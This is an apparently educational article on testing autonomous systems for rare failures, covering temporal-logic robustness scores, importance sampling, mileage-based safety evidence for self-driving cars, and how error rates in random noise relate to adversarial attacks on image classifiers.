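# Finding Rare Failures in Autonomous Systems: Adversarial Search, Rare-Event Sampling and What They Mean for Attackers

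## What it means to test an autonomous system for rare failures

Autonomous cars, aircraft and robots sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act, many times a second and without waiting for a person. The mature ones fail seldom, which makes them hard to test. A developer can run such a car for a very long time, on a road or in a simulator, see nothing go wrong, and still not know how it fails or how often. Engineers have therefore built methods that look for failures on purpose, with tools from optimisation, machine learning and statistics. The usual name for the field is safety validation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as investigating whether a system keeps to a safety property in the setting where it will operate. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical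 machinery interact over time.)

### The parts of the problem

In a simple example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. It measures the distance ahead twenty times a second, and every reading has a random error. The car brakes fully at the first reading of 30 metres or less and keeps braking until it stops.

The physics can come from Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, who study an emergency-braking system of this kind. Write d for the distance in metres, v for the speed and u for the braking command, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of 0.05 seconds then changes the distance and the speed like this:

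dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.05 vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 uₜ)

With the brakes off the car loses 2.53 metres per second of speed every second, and with the brakes fully on it loses 7.93.

The braking software is the *system under test*. Its *environment* is everything it acts on and reacts to, which here means the car's mechanics, the road and the stopped vehicle. A *disturbance* is anything the tester may vary to provoke a failure. Here it is the measurement error xₜ, which makes the software read dₜ + xₜ instead of dₜ. In other tests, the disturbances are gusts of wind, the weather or the moves of other drivers. Because the car runs for many steps, one test needs a sequence of errors, x = (x₁, x₂, …). Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed, so x alone determines what happens.

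Suppose the first reading comes when the car is exactly 30 metres away. With no errors, the car brakes at once and stops 4.3 metres short of the vehicle. If errors push the first six readings above 30 metres, braking starts 0.3 seconds late and the car stops with 0.3 metres to spare. If a seventh reading is also above 30 metres, the car hits the vehicle. The car covers about a metre between readings, so the seven errors have to exceed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.9 and 5.9 metres in turn. Any one of these errors alone would pass unnoticed, because a crash requires all seven in a row.

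The probability of such a run depends on the *disturbance model*, a probability distribution p(x) over sequences of disturbances in ordinary operation. Testers can fit this model to data, or take it from experts or a specification. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) use a specification in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. At every time step, they add an error to the position at which a commercial self-driving truck perceives the nearest vehicle. The errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance. They treat these figures as an upper limit that any acceptable sensor should stay within, so they did not need to measure one. A probability computed from this model therefore describes a sensor at that limit rather than any particular truck.

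### From a requirement to a score

To check thousands of runs, a computer needs the requirement "do not hit the stopped vehicle" written as a formula. Most testers write it in temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. The symbol □ means "at every moment", so the braking requirement becomes □(d > 0), where d is the distance to the vehicle.

Corso and colleagues give a richer example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. With dₕ and dᵥ for the two separations, ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the rule reads:

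□ ¬(dₕ < 500 ∧ dᵥ < 100)

A formula of this kind yields a verdict, kept or broken. It also yields a *robustness score*, a number that measures how far a run stayed from breaking the rule. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) lists the conversion rules, and there are few of them. A comparison scores its own margin, so dₕ < 500 becomes 500 − dₕ. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger. "Not" flips the sign, and "at every moment" takes the lowest score of the whole run. Working outwards from the innermost bracket, the aircraft rule turns into

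ρ = the minimum over time of max(dₕ − 500, dᵥ − 100).

Two aircraft that pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically score max(−100, 150) = 150 at that moment, which is safe. If one drops until the vertical gap is 60 feet, the score falls to −40, which breaks the rule. The cautious convention is to count a score of exactly zero as a failure.

The braking car's score is the smallest distance in the run, which is 4.3 metres when the readings are right, 0.3 after six bad ones and −0.4 after seven. The first two runs would both pass a pass-or-fail test, but the score shows that the second nearly ended in a crash, and a search algorithm can use that to decide what to try next. A stricter rule only changes the distance that counts as a crash. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) requires an automated braking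 system to stay at least 2 metres from the car in front, so the run with 0.3 metres to spare would count as a crash.

Corso and colleagues point out that the score can be an imperfect guide because it can be non-smooth and because quantities with large values can swamp the others. The non-smoothness comes from the minimums and maximums used to calculate the score. As an example of swamping, two aircraft at the same altitude and 6,000 feet apart score 5,500, and they still score 5,500 if one climbs 300 feet. Rescaling the quantities can help, but it requires their ranges, which the tester may not know beforehand.

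### Three tasks

Once there is a score and a disturbance model, a tester can set out to do three different things.

*Falsification* is the search for any disturbance that breaks the requirement:

find x such that ρ(x) ≤ 0.

A safety requirement forbids a bad event, so a single run in which the event happens is enough to refute it. Searching for such a run is called falsification. Engineers use it to discover failures they had not thought of and to learn where the system can operate safely. The failure it finds may be far-fetched, though. The car, for example, fails if each of the first seven readings is off by 10 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, this failure requires seven five-standard-deviation errors in a row.

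*Most-likely failure analysis* asks for the most plausible failure there is:

maximise p(x) subject to ρ(x) ≤ 0.

If the errors at different steps are independent, the car's most likely failure comes from errors just large enough to cause it, which are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.9 and 5.9 metres. The probability density of this sequence is about 10³³ times that of the seven 10-metre errors. The errors grow as fast as the car closes in, so the reading stays at 30 metres. An engineer who sees this will look for faults that freeze the sensor. The second task is useful because it directs repair work to the failures most likely to happen.

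*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system will fail when the disturbances come from the model:

P_fail = E[1{ρ(x) ≤ 0}], with x drawn from p(x).

The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average. Regulators and developers need this failure probability to decide whether a system is safe enough to accept. For example, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates it for a runway-detection network, and the estimates supplement the work of certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

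The braking example can be solved by hand. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the chances that the seven errors are large enough are 0.5, 0.31, 0.16, 0.068, 0.024, 0.0068 and 0.0016. Their product, the probability of a crash, is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or four crashes in ten billion approaches. If the sensor is instead miscalibrated, so that a single error with the same standard deviation applies to the whole approach, a crash only requires that error to exceed 5.9 metres. The probability is then 0.0016, or about one approach in 600. The risk is nearly four million times higher, even though the car and the typical size of the error are the same.

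Innes and Ramamoorthy give a more extreme example, in which an obstacle detector works on 99 per cent of images, receives 20 images a second, and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle for a full second. The failure probability is then 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This figure also holds only if the misses are independent, and a detector that cannot recognise a vehicle in one image will often fail on the next, nearly identical one. When an estimated failure probability is very small, the disturbance model is therefore the first thing to check.

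The third task contains the other two, as Moss and colleagues note. To estimate P_fail well, a tester has to learn the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to the disturbances that cause failure:

p(x | failure) = p(x) · 1{ρ(x) ≤ 0} / P_fail.

Any sample from the distribution of failures is a falsification, and the distribution's peak is the most likely failure. A tester who has found one failure, even the most likely one, cannot tell from it how often the system fails.

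### Black-box and white-box testing

The calculations above were possible because the braking rule is one sentence long. In a real car, a neural network may use camera images to estimate the distance, and another network or a large planning program may choose the braking command.

A tester who treats such a system as a *black box* feeds in disturbances and observes the output, without using any knowledge of the system's internals. Warner and colleagues connected their search algorithm to the truck's planning software by passing messages, without modifying the software. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers had even less access. They could not see the simulator's state and controlled it only through the seed of its random-number generator. This arrangement suits a company that wants outsiders to test its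 product without learning how it works. Black-box testing cannot prove that no failure exists unless it tries every possibility.

*White-box* testing uses knowledge of the system's internals. Its strongest form, formal verification, either finds a failure or proves that there is none. This is difficult because a proof has to cover every possible run. Verification programs do this by computing with ranges. They use the range of possible distances to bound the range of images, then the range of braking commands, then the range of distances one step later, and so on. Each bound is too wide, and over hundreds of steps the excess builds up until the computed range of positions touches the obstacle, although no actual run would. The program must then split the problem into smaller pieces and try again on each of them.

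In 2020 Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) generally too large for such methods. The methods have since improved considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program in the annual contest settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks included a 13,000-parameter network for aircraft collision avoidance and a 138-million-parameter image classifier. But the problems for the large classifier concerned small pixel changes to particular images, whereas whether a vehicle stops in time depends on how the network, camera and car interact over many steps. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

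Akinwande and colleagues show how much computing it takes to answer the full question. They divided all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one, either by proving it safe or by finding a collision. Because no formula describes a camera, they replaced it with a small network that generated images of 32 by 32 pixels. On greyscale images they settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in the other 3,464. Most of those collisions were unavoidable, because just under a third of the cells start too close for even full braking to prevent one. The work took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors. On colour images, they settled 82 per cent of the cells in 550 hours.

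They also compared networks for reading the distance, allowing about ten hours to verify each. They proved 120 cells safe with a network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a network of 1.73 million parameters and a different design. The larger network judged distances more than twice as accurately, so the network a developer would prefer to put in a car was harder to verify. All these proofs apply to the stand-in camera, with no formal guarantee that it matches a real one. Testers therefore mostly use black-box methods for whole vehicles with large networks.

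### Two kinds of risk estimate, and two kinds of adversary

A black-box tester can estimate P_fail in two ways. A *frequency-based estimate* counts failures, either in ordinary operation or in *Monte Carlo testing*, where the tester draws disturbances at random from p(x). If x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sequence of disturbances in run i, the estimate after N runs is

(1/N) Σ 1{ρ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0}, with each x⁽ⁱ⁾ drawn from p.

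A *rare-event estimate* comes from sampling failures on purpose and correcting for how unlikely they are. The basic technique is *importance sampling*. The tester draws from another distribution, the *proposal distribution* q(x), under which failures are common, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its true likelihood to its likelihood under q:

(1/N) Σ [p(x⁽ⁱ⁾) / q(x⁽ⁱ⁾)] · 1{ρ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0}, with each x⁽ⁱ⁾ drawn from q.

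For the car with independent errors, a good proposal centres the seven errors on the stuck-reading sequence. Each reading then has an even chance of being bad enough, so the car crashes in one run out of 128. Monte Carlo testing would need more than two billion runs to expect a single crash. To correct for the extra crashes, the estimate counts each one, on average, as about one eighteen-millionth of a crash. This correction makes the estimate right on average, provided that q gives some chance to every failure that p allows.

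Both formulas estimate the same number, but a rare-event estimate requires an explicit disturbance model, p(x), and usually a simulator in which to impose the disturbances. Counting crashes on the road requires neither, because the disturbances occur naturally. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV therefore calls the guarantees from rare-event estimates conditional, since they hold only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are correct. Monte Carlo testing in a simulator depends on the same two assumptions.

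In the testing literature, an "adversary" is an algorithm that picks disturbances, run by a tester who wants to improve the system. An *attacker* is a person who chooses inputs to cause harm, and those choices don't follow any disturbance model. Does a developer help an attacker by estimating risk from sampled rare failures instead of counting failures in ordinary operation? And does a low failure probability under random disturbances imply anything about how hard it is to make the system fail on purpose?

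## Theory: how many tests a small failure probability takes

The safer a system is, the more random tests it takes to find out how safe it is. This is why testers use more elaborate methods than running random tests and counting the failures.

### Counting failures

In Monte Carlo testing, each run scores 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Write P for the failure probability P_fail. The average score is then P. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared score is P as well, so the variance of one run is P − P², or P(1 − P). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, and the square root of the result is the typical error of the estimate. An error of one in a million hardly matters if P is one in ten, but it ruins the estimate if P is itself one in a million. Testers therefore measure the error as a fraction of P:

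relative error = √(P(1 − P)/N) / P = √((1 − P)/(N P))

Suppose P is one in a million and the tester wants a relative error of 10 per cent. Then N is (1 − P)/(0.1² × P), which is about 100/P, or 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The braking car with independent errors, which crashes about four times in ten billion approaches, would need about 240 billion simulated approaches.

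The tester expects to see NP failures, so for small P the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of NP. A relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures whatever the system, but the rarer the failures are, the more tests it takes to see that many. Even then, the estimate will be off by more than 10 per cent about one time in three. To be 95 per cent sure of being within 10 per cent, the tester needs about 384 failures.

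With far too few runs, the estimated failure probability is usually zero. If P is one in a million and the tester makes 100,000 runs, about nine times in ten there are no failures and the estimate is 0. Otherwise, the estimate is at least ten times too high. The estimates average out to P over many repetitions, but that doesn't help a tester who runs the experiment once. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on evaluating autonomous vehicles, warns that rarity leads to underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

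### What a clean record proves

A tester who has seen no failures can still put a ceiling on P. The chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − P)ᴺ, which shrinks as P grows. The tester finds the P at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance, and rejects anything higher:

(1 − P)ᴺ = 0.05

N ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small P, ln(1 − P) is nearly −P, so the upper limit on P is about 3/N. After a million runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in fewer than about three runs per million.

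In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car company that must show fewer than one crash per 100 million miles, and they estimate that this would take at least 100 million miles of testing. Driving 100 million miles without a crash would give only 63 per cent confidence that the crash rate is that low. The company would need 300 million crash-free miles for 95 per cent confidence.

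*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American policy institute, applied this calculation to road deaths. It used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

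The human death rate has changed since then. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put it at 1.10 for 2025 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which means 272 million miles are required. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million. The second half of the year is usually deadlier, so the full-year rate will probably be higher. In 2021, when the rate reached 1.38, 217 million miles would have been enough. It is something of a coincidence that the requirement for 2025 is nearly unchanged, and Kalra and Paddock had cautioned that human performance changes over time.

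The test is also hard to pass, even for a fleet safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, because the distance was chosen to give that figure. A fleet twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, reaching the same level of confidence takes 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, so strictly speaking a software update that changes how the cars drive restarts the count.

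Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate, or to show that it beats human drivers by 20 per cent. Their answers, all at 95 per cent confidence, are:

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
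| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion comes from the counting argument above. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so a precision of 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. The last row shows the mileage at which a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer has an 80 per cent chance of proving it. That mileage grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, and a fleet only 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles.

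*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such mileage estimates, including RAND's, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for the 11 billion, because a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would cause about 99 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30. Their conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale holds for deaths. For crashes and injuries, a modest fleet could drive the distances in the first row of the table.

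### Importance sampling, step by step

Importance sampling gets round the wait. To see why its reweighting works, start from the failure probability as an average over the disturbance model:

P = ∫ 1{ρ(x) ≤ 0} p(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by the density of a proposal distribution, q(x), leaves the value unchanged:

P = ∫ 1{ρ(x) ≤ 0} · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is now an average over q. Each failure contributes its *importance weight*, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and each safe run contributes 0.

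Each score has mean P, and so does the average of N of them, which is what it means for the estimate to be unbiased. This holds for any q that leaves no possible failure out, so the choice among them affects only the variance, which for a single draw is

∫ [p(x)²/q(x)] · 1{ρ(x) ≤ 0} dx − P²

The integral becomes large if q is small somewhere that p is not. The best q is the failure distribution, p(x) · 1{ρ(x) ≤ 0}/P, which makes the whole expression zero. Dividing p(x) by this q gives a weight of exactly P for every draw, so a single run would give the answer.

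The formula for this ideal proposal contains P, the number the tester is trying to find, and using it requires knowing in advance which disturbances cause failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that a tester needs samples of failures to fit a good proposal, but needs a good proposal to produce those samples. Practical algorithms start with a poor proposal and improve it as they find failures.

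The ideal proposal changes slightly when the tester controls only part of the randomness. Uesato and colleagues choose the starting conditions of a run and leave the rest to chance, so a given start x fails with some probability f(x) between 0 and 1. The tester then minimises the integral of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), and the best proposal is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If two starts are equally common but one always fails and the other fails once in a hundred runs, the tester should draw the second a tenth as often as the first.

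### One example in full

Suppose a system fails whenever a single disturbance x exceeds 4, and x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about 3.2 in 100,000. Estimating it with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 3.2 million runs, according to the formula for Monte Carlo testing.

For the proposal, move the same bell curve so that its centre is at 4. The two densities have the same constant in front, which cancels, and the weight is

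w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x)

Half the draws now land above 4 and fail. A failure at 4 has a weight of e⁻⁸, about 1/3,000, and a failure at 5 has a weight of e⁻¹², about 1/163,000. The average weight of the failing draws is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Since the other half of the draws count as zero, the overall average is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the true failure probability.

To find how many draws this takes, the tester needs the average squared score, which is the integral of w(x)² q(x) over x > 4. Because w(x)q(x) = p(x), the integrand equals w(x)p(x). Completing the square in the exponent, 8 − 4x − x²/2 = 16 − (x + 4)²/2, turns it into e¹⁶ times a bell curve centred on −4. The part of that curve above 4 lies more than eight standard deviations from its centre. Writing T(a) for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a, the average squared score is

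e¹⁶ · T(8) = (8.89 × 10⁶) × (6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶) = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

Dividing by P², which is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, gives 5.5. Subtracting 1 gives 4.5, the squared relative error of a single draw. With N draws it is 4.5/N, and setting this equal to 0.1² gives N = 450. Monte Carlo testing needs 3.2 million runs to reach the same relative error.

The advantage grows as failures become rarer. If the system fails only above 6, P is about one in a billion and Monte Carlo testing needs 100 billion runs, but a proposal centred on 6 needs about 690. *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) derives the general formula behind these figures. In one dimension, the number of runs needed with a proposal centred on the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the failure probability falls faster than exponentially.

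### How the method fails

These results depend on the proposal. If the tester centres it on 8 instead of 4, practically every draw fails, yet the same calculation gives 1.1 million draws for a 10 per cent error. Most draws land near 8, where a failure has almost no weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the occasional draw near 4, where the weight is close to 1. A tester who stopped at 450 draws would usually get an estimate dozens of times too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) points out that hitting failures more often does not by itself produce a better estimate than Monte Carlo testing. The same problem arises with language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term *under-coverage* for a proposal that puts too little probability on failures that matter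 under the original distribution.

A missed failure mode is worse. If the system in the example also fails when x is below −3, the true failure probability is 1.4 in 1,000. A tester who doesn't know this might still use the proposal centred on 4. That proposal is positive everywhere, so the estimate is still unbiased in theory. But −3 is seven standard deviations from the proposal's centre, so a draw below it turns up only about once in 800 billion draws. The tester will see 450 draws, half of them failures, and report a failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with an estimated error of 10 per cent. The reported probability is 44 times too low. Repeating the experiment gives the same answer, and the usual checks on the weights find nothing wrong, because no draw reached the second mode. Arief and colleagues stress that such an underestimate can get past standard diagnostics.

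A quick check is to also make some ordinary random runs. Here, 3,000 draws from p would produce about four failures, whereas the importance-sampling estimate predicts 0.1. The check catches a missed mode only if the mode's probability is roughly 3/N or more, which makes it likely to appear in N random runs. The tester has to find rarer modes another way.

The standard remedy is a mixture of proposals, one for each mode. Each proposal is centred on a *dominating point*, which *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes as the most likely failure in its region. If half the draws centre on 4 and half on −3, about 740 draws bring the error back to 10 per cent. For a simulated vehicle, however, the dominating points are not known in advance, and finding all of them is itself a search problem.

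The number of draws needed can also grow exponentially with dimension. Bai and colleagues consider a failure that requires d independent normal disturbances all to exceed the same threshold. The average squared score divided by P² is then the one-dimensional figure raised to the power d. With a threshold of 4, going from one disturbance to ten raises it from 5.5 to about 26 million, and a 10 per cent error then takes 2.6 billion draws. Only one draw in 1,024 produces a failure. Monte Carlo testing would be hopeless at a true probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, but 2.6 billion runs of a vehicle simulator are hardly practical either. The braking car is a milder case, with seven errors and lower thresholds. Centring the proposal on the stuck-reading sequence gives a 10 per cent error after about 170,000 runs.

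Long runs are a problem even when most of the disturbances are irrelevant. The weight of a run is a product with one factor per time step, and Delecki and colleagues note that the variance rises roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem. Once the car starts braking, for example, later readings make no difference. Suppose a poor proposal still shifts forty of them by half a standard deviation each. Each shift multiplies the average squared score by e^0.25, or 1.28, so forty of them multiply it by 22,000. The number of runs needed rises from 170,000 to nearly four billion because of changes that have no effect on whether the car crashes. A good proposal has to leave irrelevant disturbances unchanged, which is difficult when the system is a black box.

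### Why a single failure gives no probability

Optimisation can find a failure in far fewer runs than any of these methods need, but a single failure does not show how likely failure is. Suppose a search returns a failure at x = 4.0005, with x again standard normal. If the system fails everywhere above 4, the failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If it fails only between 4 and 4.001, the probability is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If it fails above 4 and also below −3, the probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³. The same search result is consistent with all three probabilities, which span a factor of 10,000. The density p(x) at the failure is known, but the failure probability is the density added up over every region where the system fails, and one point does not show how large its region is or whether there are others.

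The share of failures among a search's runs is also a poor estimate of the failure probability, because it depends on how strongly the algorithm steered the tests towards failure. An optimiser that picks each test based on the last usually has no density q(x) from which to compute a weight. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, caution that speeding up the sampling may make the probabilities misleading.

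Engineers use the first-order reliability method to estimate the probability of failure from the *most likely* failure. The method measures how many standard deviations that failure lies from ordinary conditions and assumes that everything beyond a flat boundary at that distance also fails. This assumption is exactly right for a system that fails above 4. For the braking car, the most likely crash lies 4.7 standard deviations out, which the method converts into a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is nearly three thousand times lower because the car crashes only when all seven errors are large enough, which confines crashes to a narrow corner of the space beyond the boundary.

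## Theory: what a failure rate in random noise says about deliberate attacks

An attacker chooses the disturbance, so the failure probability matters less to them than the size of the smallest change that will make the system fail. The two quantities are related geometrically, closely in some systems and barely in others. Researchers have worked out this relationship mainly for image classifiers, such as the networks that cars use to recognize road signs, where the disturbance is a change to the image's pixel values.

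### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation s to each of a picture's n pixel values. A classifier that labels the clean picture correctly mislabels some fraction m of the noisy copies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use m to predict the straight-line distance from the clean picture to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

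For a linear classifier the prediction is exact. Such a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold, so a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. The errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of the boundary. Let D be the distance from the clean picture to the boundary. Noise causes an error only if it moves the picture by more than D straight towards the boundary, and the noise in any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. Therefore

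m = Φ(−D/s), or D = −s Φ⁻¹(m)

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The first-order reliability method uses the same formula to turn a distance into a probability.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies at s = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, n, but the typical length of the noise is s√n, which grows with n. With three pixel values the typical length is 0.17, less than the distance to the error. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the typical length is 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions and moves the picture only about 0.1 along the direction towards the error, whereas an attacker can put the whole change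 into that direction.

The braking car has only seven disturbances, so its attacker has no such advantage. Seven errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres have a typical combined length of 5.3 metres, but causing the nearest crash requires 9.4 metres. The formula would overestimate that length as 12.3 metres because the car's crashes don't fill a half-space.

### The isoperimetric bound

A theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, covers error regions of every shape. Its name comes from an older problem, which asks what shape encloses a given area with the shortest fence. (The answer is a circle.) For Gaussian noise the corresponding shape is a half-space: among all regions that the noise hits with a given probability, the half-space has the fewest noisy points close to it. If the noise lands in the error region E with probability m, then for a noisy point x and any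 distance ε

P(x is within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/s)

and the two sides are equal when E is a half-space. The right-hand side reaches one half at ε = −s Φ⁻¹(m). At least half of the noisy points therefore lie within that distance of an error, which puts an upper limit on their median distance:

median distance ≤ −s Φ⁻¹(m), for m below one half.

This is the same expression as before, but it now limits the distance to the nearest error from noisy points rather than from the clean picture. These distances can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier is right about every image within 5.71 of the clean picture and wrong about every image farther away. With s = 0.1 and 3,072 values per image, it mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies. Half of all the noisy copies lie within about 0.17 of an error, which satisfies the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error.

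| Error rate in noise | Upper limit on the median distance | Limit at s = 0.1 | Limit as a share of typical noise length, for 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 0.23 | 4.2% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 0.48 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0s | 0.60 | 10.8% |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls by a factor of ten million, but the limit grows by a factor of only 2.6. Even when the error rate is one in a billion, for half of the noisy points a change about a ninth as long as the noise is enough to cause an error. Ford and colleagues calculate that with much stronger noise, s = 0.6, the error rate has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the limit exceeds 5. Monte Carlo testing would take about 10¹⁷ runs to measure a rate that low to within 10 per cent.

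### How real classifiers compared in 2019

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. They used two collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1 per cent of its noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with a gradient attack, which changes the picture step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error.

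For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to the half-space prediction. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of one panda photograph at s = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024. The formula was least accurate for networks trained on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training, where errors were farther away than predicted.

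When distances were measured from noisy copies instead, the medians for five networks were close to the isoperimetric limit. According to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), only regions that resemble half-spaces can come close to this limit. However, a gradient attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured, and further from the limit.

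Ford and colleagues concluded that networks that make errors in noise should also be expected to make errors near clean pictures, and that resistance to noise and resistance to attack should improve together. They found an exception in a network for handwritten digits. Adversarial training made it harder to attack, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise fell from 96.9 to 78.2 per cent. The network had apparently learnt to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

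### Probabilistic robustness

Later researchers have studied the same question using *probabilistic robustness*, the probability that a classifier still labels a picture correctly after a small random change. It equals one minus the failure probability when the disturbances are limited to small changes to one picture. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose it as a middle course between average and worst-case performance, requiring robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". A tester can set a tolerance, say 1 per cent, and count the pictures for which at least 99 per cent of the random changes leave the label correct, though an attacker may still be able to find a change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture that passed.

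Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 networks. These are their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 to each pixel value:

| Training | Correct in random noise | Correct under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 99.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.6% | 46.3% |

The noise column covers only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise. The results confirm half of what Ford and colleagues expected. Adversarial training improved both measures, but training with noise improved only one. Ford and colleagues had found that training with noise also moved errors moderately farther away, but that gain can still leave every picture within an attacker's reach. The noise scores of the last two networks differ by half a percentage point, yet an attacker can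 fool one on every picture and the other on only about half.

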